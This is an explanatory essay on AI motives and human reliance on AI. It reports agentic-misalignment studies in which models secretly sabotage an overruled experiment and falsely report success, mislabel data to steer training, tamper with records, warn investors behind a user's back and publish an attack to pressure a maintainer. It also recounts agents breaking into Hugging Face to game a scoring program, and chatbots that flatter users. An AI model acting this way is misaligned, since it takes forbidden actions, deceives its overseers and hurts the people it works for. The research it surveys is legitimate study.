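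In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They invented scenarios, refined the promising ones and ran the final versions 20 times per model. They warn that this method finds failures but doesn't rank the models fairly, because they adapted the scenarios to some models more than others.

In one scenario, an AI lab plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent running the experiment has objected on that model's behalf, and its manager has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those, it made the experiment do nothing and reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the ten other models never did in their 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they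 told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, which may partly explain its behaviour.

Claude models disobeyed less openly. Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. In each case, the other AI had refused to help with mass surveillance or with an experiment meant to cause distress in AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the Claude models that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse.

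Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would encourage refusals, it was wrong in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. The records and the correct label hadn't changed, so the models were evidently choosing labels for their effects. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 6.7% of attempts and usually declined to give a valid label.

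A model that acquires human moral concern can become harder to control because of it, even without greed or love of power. Many people might think a human clerk was brave for falsifying a record to obstruct mass surveillance. But someone who relies on an AI to check other AI systems needs honest labels from it, even when it disapproves of how the labels will be used.

Lynch and colleagues also found the opposite failure in a scenario where the founder of a failing company asks an AI to help hide a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. GPT-5.5 helped with the cover-up in some runs and contacted the investors without telling the founder in others. An AI with no moral resistance is easy to use for wrongdoing. GPT-5.5 might have been right about this founder when it warned the investors,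 but the warning would have done serious damage if it had misread the accounts. The safest response in both kinds of case was to refuse openly, which requires some conscience and some deference.

These were simulations, but a similar problem has occurred in real use. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, free charting software. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. This looks like wounded pride, but it could also be a tactic for getting the change accepted. Training text contains enough angry posts by programmers to supply the wording in either case.

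### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is the best real case for studying apparent motives, because investigators could read what many of the agents wrote while they acted. OpenAI had been testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They also found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

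METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that took part in the exchange and about 700 that joined the attack. It also examines why they joined. An AI sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each of them several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
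|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main aim seemed to be understanding the scoring program, and for about 30 it seemed to be finding solutions or other agents' work. The overall pattern is clear, although METR's staff didn't have time to check this sorting carefully, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

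The agents had already found answers that would have passed. They attacked a real company largely because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI's version didn't check that.

Little of this resembles human ambition. The agents sought access and passwords, and a few directed the work of many others, but mostly to get a better score. One of the main coordinators seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when it found nothing there that would help with scoring, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from humans rather than from automated checks.

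The agents also did not cling to their own survival. Some agreed to experiments likely to end their runs or ruin their chance of passing, so that other agents could learn from the result. "Sacrifice rational," one concluded. But many of these agents believed their scores were already lost, so they gave up less than it seems.

Narrow task pursuit explains more of what happened. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. However, an agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to help others to its own disadvantage. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help them, and METR saw no sign of them leaving the common work to others. Mostly, the agents pursued a passing score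 far beyond the limits of the task and were unexpectedly loyal to one another.

They also had something like a weak conscience. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another asked whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected. Their doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it," and continued. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent actually alerted one.

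People who think that resembling humans gives AIs human faults can point to the agents' conformity, since "everyone else is doing it" is a very human excuse. The agents' excitement at finding each other would suit characters in a heist film, and Marks and colleagues could say that the agents played a familiar kind of character, competitors who cheat together. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that OpenAI wanted models that were good at security work and got models that attacked a company to find out how a test was marked. But people could easily understand the purpose of the attack, which fits less well with Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of AI as an inscrutable alien.

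Researchers would have to study the model at different stages of its training to find out which explanation is right. If it behaved this way as soon as it learned to play an assistant, the likely source would be the characters in human text. If the behaviour appeared only after long training for high scores, the scoring would be the more likely cause. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

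## What relying on AI does to human decisions

An AI system with no motives of its own can still weaken human control if its users stop judging for themselves. The benefits office kept two officers to approve its decisions because they were supposed to notice when the model was wrong. Psychologists can measure how often people notice such errors.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

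Shaw and Nave gave seven such puzzles to 359 people in a laboratory. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
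| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% on average, compared with 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong advice weren't measurably less confident than the rest.

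Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how common it was. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, so many people who accepted them would have given them anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, because the experiment randomized who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. The researchers also recorded only the answers, so they can't distinguish a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing from one who copied the answer. Few people would expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time, so it wasn't foolish to trust it. Shaw and Nave agree that it can be sensible to defer to a system that usually does better.

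In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot often got 71.3% of puzzles right when the chatbot was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. This shows that people can check more carefully when they have a reason to, but not whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Frequent users in the rewarded group still did 44 points better when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

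Shaw and Nave describe AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential as the other two in today's decisions. Their three experiments show that many people will accept a confident wrong answer when they could have worked out the right one themselves. But the experiments used only one kind of puzzle, so they can't establish that AI influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

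### What a human check is worth

Suppose an official decides cases correctly 75% of the time and an AI does so 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the cases that the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the official. The official accepts 90% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, much as Shaw and Nave's participants did, and otherwise decides alone. The share of correct decisions is

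0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75) + 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.8925,

or about 89%, which is much better than the official's 75%. But the AI gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. The official would have decided 75 of those correctly without it, and now decides only 15 correctly.

The official's review makes the decisions slightly worse than the AI's own. In 1,000 cases, the official corrects 15 of the AI's mistakes but adds 22 or 23 by rejecting correct answers and then deciding wrongly. To break even, the official would have to reject 30% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 20%. An official who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would make the fewest mistakes by accepting them all, which would give 90% accuracy but would remove human oversight.

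The calculation assumes that officials are no more likely than usual to be right when they reject an answer. But officials may reject a wrong answer because they know the right one, in which case they would correct up to 20 mistakes instead of 15.

If the AI tends to go wrong on cases that people also find hard, the official alone might get only 40% of those cases right, and would then correct only 8 of the AI's 100 mistakes. For the official still to be right 75% of the time overall, they must be right on about 79% of the other cases, and the combined accuracy still rounds to 89%. A manager who looked only at that figure wouldn't notice that the official now catches about half as many mistakes.

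People often notice a mistake because they expected a different answer. If the AI makes the mistake they would have made, nothing prompts them to look again. Shaw and Nave's chatbot made this kind of mistake, and evidence that models and people get the same everyday problems wrong suggests that it also happens outside the laboratory. A bizarre mistake is easier to catch if the person knows the subject well enough to recognize it as bizarre. An office could add a second official to check the answer, but someone with the same training may miss the same mistakes.

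### Whether a human manner earns too much trust

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for producing sexualised images of children. Grok had written the apology because a user asked for one, and when a user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, it wrote that too. Reporters had treated text written on request as an admission by someone responsible, and readers could easily have concluded that xAI had admitted fault.

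Unlike anecdotes, experiments that change only the language can show that human-like language causes misplaced trust. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated chatbot. It either wrote its answers or also spoke them, and it called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard a voice found the chatbot more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings, but only for one topic.

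Human-like wording can also reduce trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Human-like wording may therefore be better for warning people about a chatbot's mistakes, if developers make the chatbot express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

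Displayed reasoning seems to be a more consistent source of excess trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, describes a further experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

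Readers tend to take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right, but they use it better when it gives them something to check, such as a source or a contradiction.

### Persuasion

Shaw and Nave's chatbot only responded to people's questions, but an AI can also try to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who argue competitively or professionally. The project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

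In the main experiments, participants each rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't say whether the partner was a person or an AI. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
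|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers among 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, been paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI with a tool that also showed them how it would have replied at any point in their old conversations. When they returned, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

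The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants found the slower AI more human-like than the fast one, but they thought its arguments were weaker and said they had learned less. The AI was therefore more persuasive when it behaved less like a person, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeming human, because the slower AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

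Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Averaging inflates both figures, and a correlation can't prove that more claims caused more persuasion. Participants were bad at detecting falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

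People lose nothing by changing a rating, so the researchers also tested whether they would give away money. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more.

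When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore doesn't permanently convert many people, but it could still matter on the day before an election. Nobody has tested what happens when people talk with a persuasive AI every week.

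The experimental conditions favored the AI. People were paid to keep chatting with a stranger by text, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared arguments or type while they waited for a reply. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might be more persuasive. The AI argued for whatever position the researchers gave it, but in ordinary use, the company that builds a model could decide which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI with aims of its own could use the same ability to persuade the people who audit it.

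### Loss of skill

A person who checks an AI's work needs to stay good at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines whether doctors who use AI lose skill at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they inspect the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors used to the system performed without it.

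One study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before an AI system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

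Another result makes the fall harder to interpret. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the doctors had only lost skill and the AI had made up for it, the rate should have been at least as high as before. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse without it. Once they adjusted for other factors, the difference between the two rates was small enough to be chance, so the study can't settle the matter.

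Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have begun to search less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. If so, their attention might return quickly once the AI is gone. A new doctor who has always had AI might never learn to search well, but the study included no beginners.

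Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies need to confirm the effect and that there is no established solution to it. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI and still found fewer adenomas, so requiring doctors to do this may not solve the problem.

Losing a skill does not always reduce people's control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but still get where they want to go using satellite navigation. The loss matters more when people need the skill to tell whether the machine is right, or to carry on when it fails.

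### Distorted judgement in ordinary use

Laboratory experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement in daily life. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a person's judgement:

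- *Reality distortion*: the AI encourages a false belief, for example by confirming that the government is stalking the user.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it.

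No person read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The small model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The resulting rates are therefore rough.

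Reality distortion was the most common severe problem. It was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot that had 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software, the most common use.

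These ratings measure potential harm, so a conversation could count as severe even if the user ignored everything the AI wrote. The researchers therefore also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret, and people who adopt a false belief don't usually know it is false.

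In most of the worst cases, the user asked for the judgement and the AI supplied it. Claude enthusiastically agreed with delusions users already had more often than it invented new ones, which it rarely did. Users then built on its agreement. Claude behaved like a flattering friend, and the cause may be the same, because developers train models partly on what people like.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those that had led people to adopt false beliefs. Ratings fell only when people had acted and regretted it. However, the model Anthropic uses in training to predict which responses people prefer neither clearly favoured nor clearly penalised such responses. The ratings therefore show why developers might be tempted to train models to respond this way, but not that Anthropic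 did so.

The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The data come from a single company's chatbot, and others may flatter their users more or less.

People can ask an AI for advice without giving up control, as patients do when they follow a doctor's advice. The study's criterion is whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect what they care about. Chat logs are weak evidence of what someone cares about, so the study is better at showing where the risk lies than at measuring it.

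### Simulated citizens

Institutions can also consult AI instead of people. Companies and researchers already use language models to predict how customers or voters would answer a survey, because simulated respondents cost almost nothing and don't drop out.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as it predicted each person would. It matched about 69% of a person's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

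Two hours of interview is far more than most organisations would collect. Simulations of individuals can do much worse with less, or different, information. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built simulations from people's answers to a long survey and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only about 0.2.

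Simulations are better at averages, but even those can mislead. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as Americans of various ages, races and political views, and compared the results with a real national survey. The averages were often close, but the simulated people disagreed with each other too little. An official who used such a survey might conclude that a divided town was nearly unanimous. The simulation also often misjudged how people's characteristics related to their opinions. Small changes in wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

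Better models will probably reduce these errors, but consulting people does more than reveal their opinions. Suppose a council wants to cancel its last evening bus. A simulation might correctly forecast that 60% of residents would approve. At a public meeting, a nurse could explain that the night shift takes that bus to the hospital, which nobody at the council had thought to ask about, and her neighbours might change their minds. If the council went ahead anyway, she could organise a petition or vote against the councillors. A simulated nurse could raise the same objection if prompted well, but it couldn't put pressure on the council afterwards.

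Even a perfect forecast of people's answers would leave them with less say if a council used it instead of asking them, because the council would choose the questions and decide what to do with the replies. Simulations are less of a threat when a council uses them to prepare for a consultation, for example to find confusing questions before real people see them.

### Keeping human judgement in use

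Relying on AI often improves decisions. Shaw and Nave's participants did far better with a chatbot that answered correctly than they did alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues point to experiments in which chatbots lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Refusing AI altogether would preserve people's independence, but they would make mistakes that AI could have prevented.

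In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI but made the decisions themselves. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the system scored each scan for risk, and staff sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on the scans. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual one and cut the number of readings by 44%. The AI scores helped radiologists focus on the riskiest scans, whereas the two officers in the benefits office had no such guidance. The approach still depends on the score, because a cancer that the AI rates as low risk gets one human reading instead of two. The trial also didn't measure whether radiologists' own skills changed over many years.

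Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to either make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, though they still accepted some.

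Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought. If officials in the earlier example wrote down their decisions before seeing the AI's, the office could review every case where the two differed. If their errors were independent, the official would be right in 75 of the AI's 100 mistakes, so a careful review could catch far more than 15. If they shared errors, the official would be right in only 40 and would give the same wrong answer as the AI in many of the other 60. To catch those, the office would need other evidence, such as a visit to the claimant or a later check on what happened.

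Meeting the requirement would take time, since the officials would have to read every file. An office that brought in AI to save reading time would be tempted to drop the requirement or apply it only to a random sample of cases. A sample would at least keep the officials in practice and show how often they disagree with the AI.

Users may resist such designs too. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best stopped them from accepting wrong suggestions. A company that judges its product by user ratings will therefore be inclined to remove these safeguards unless its customers or a regulator insist on them.
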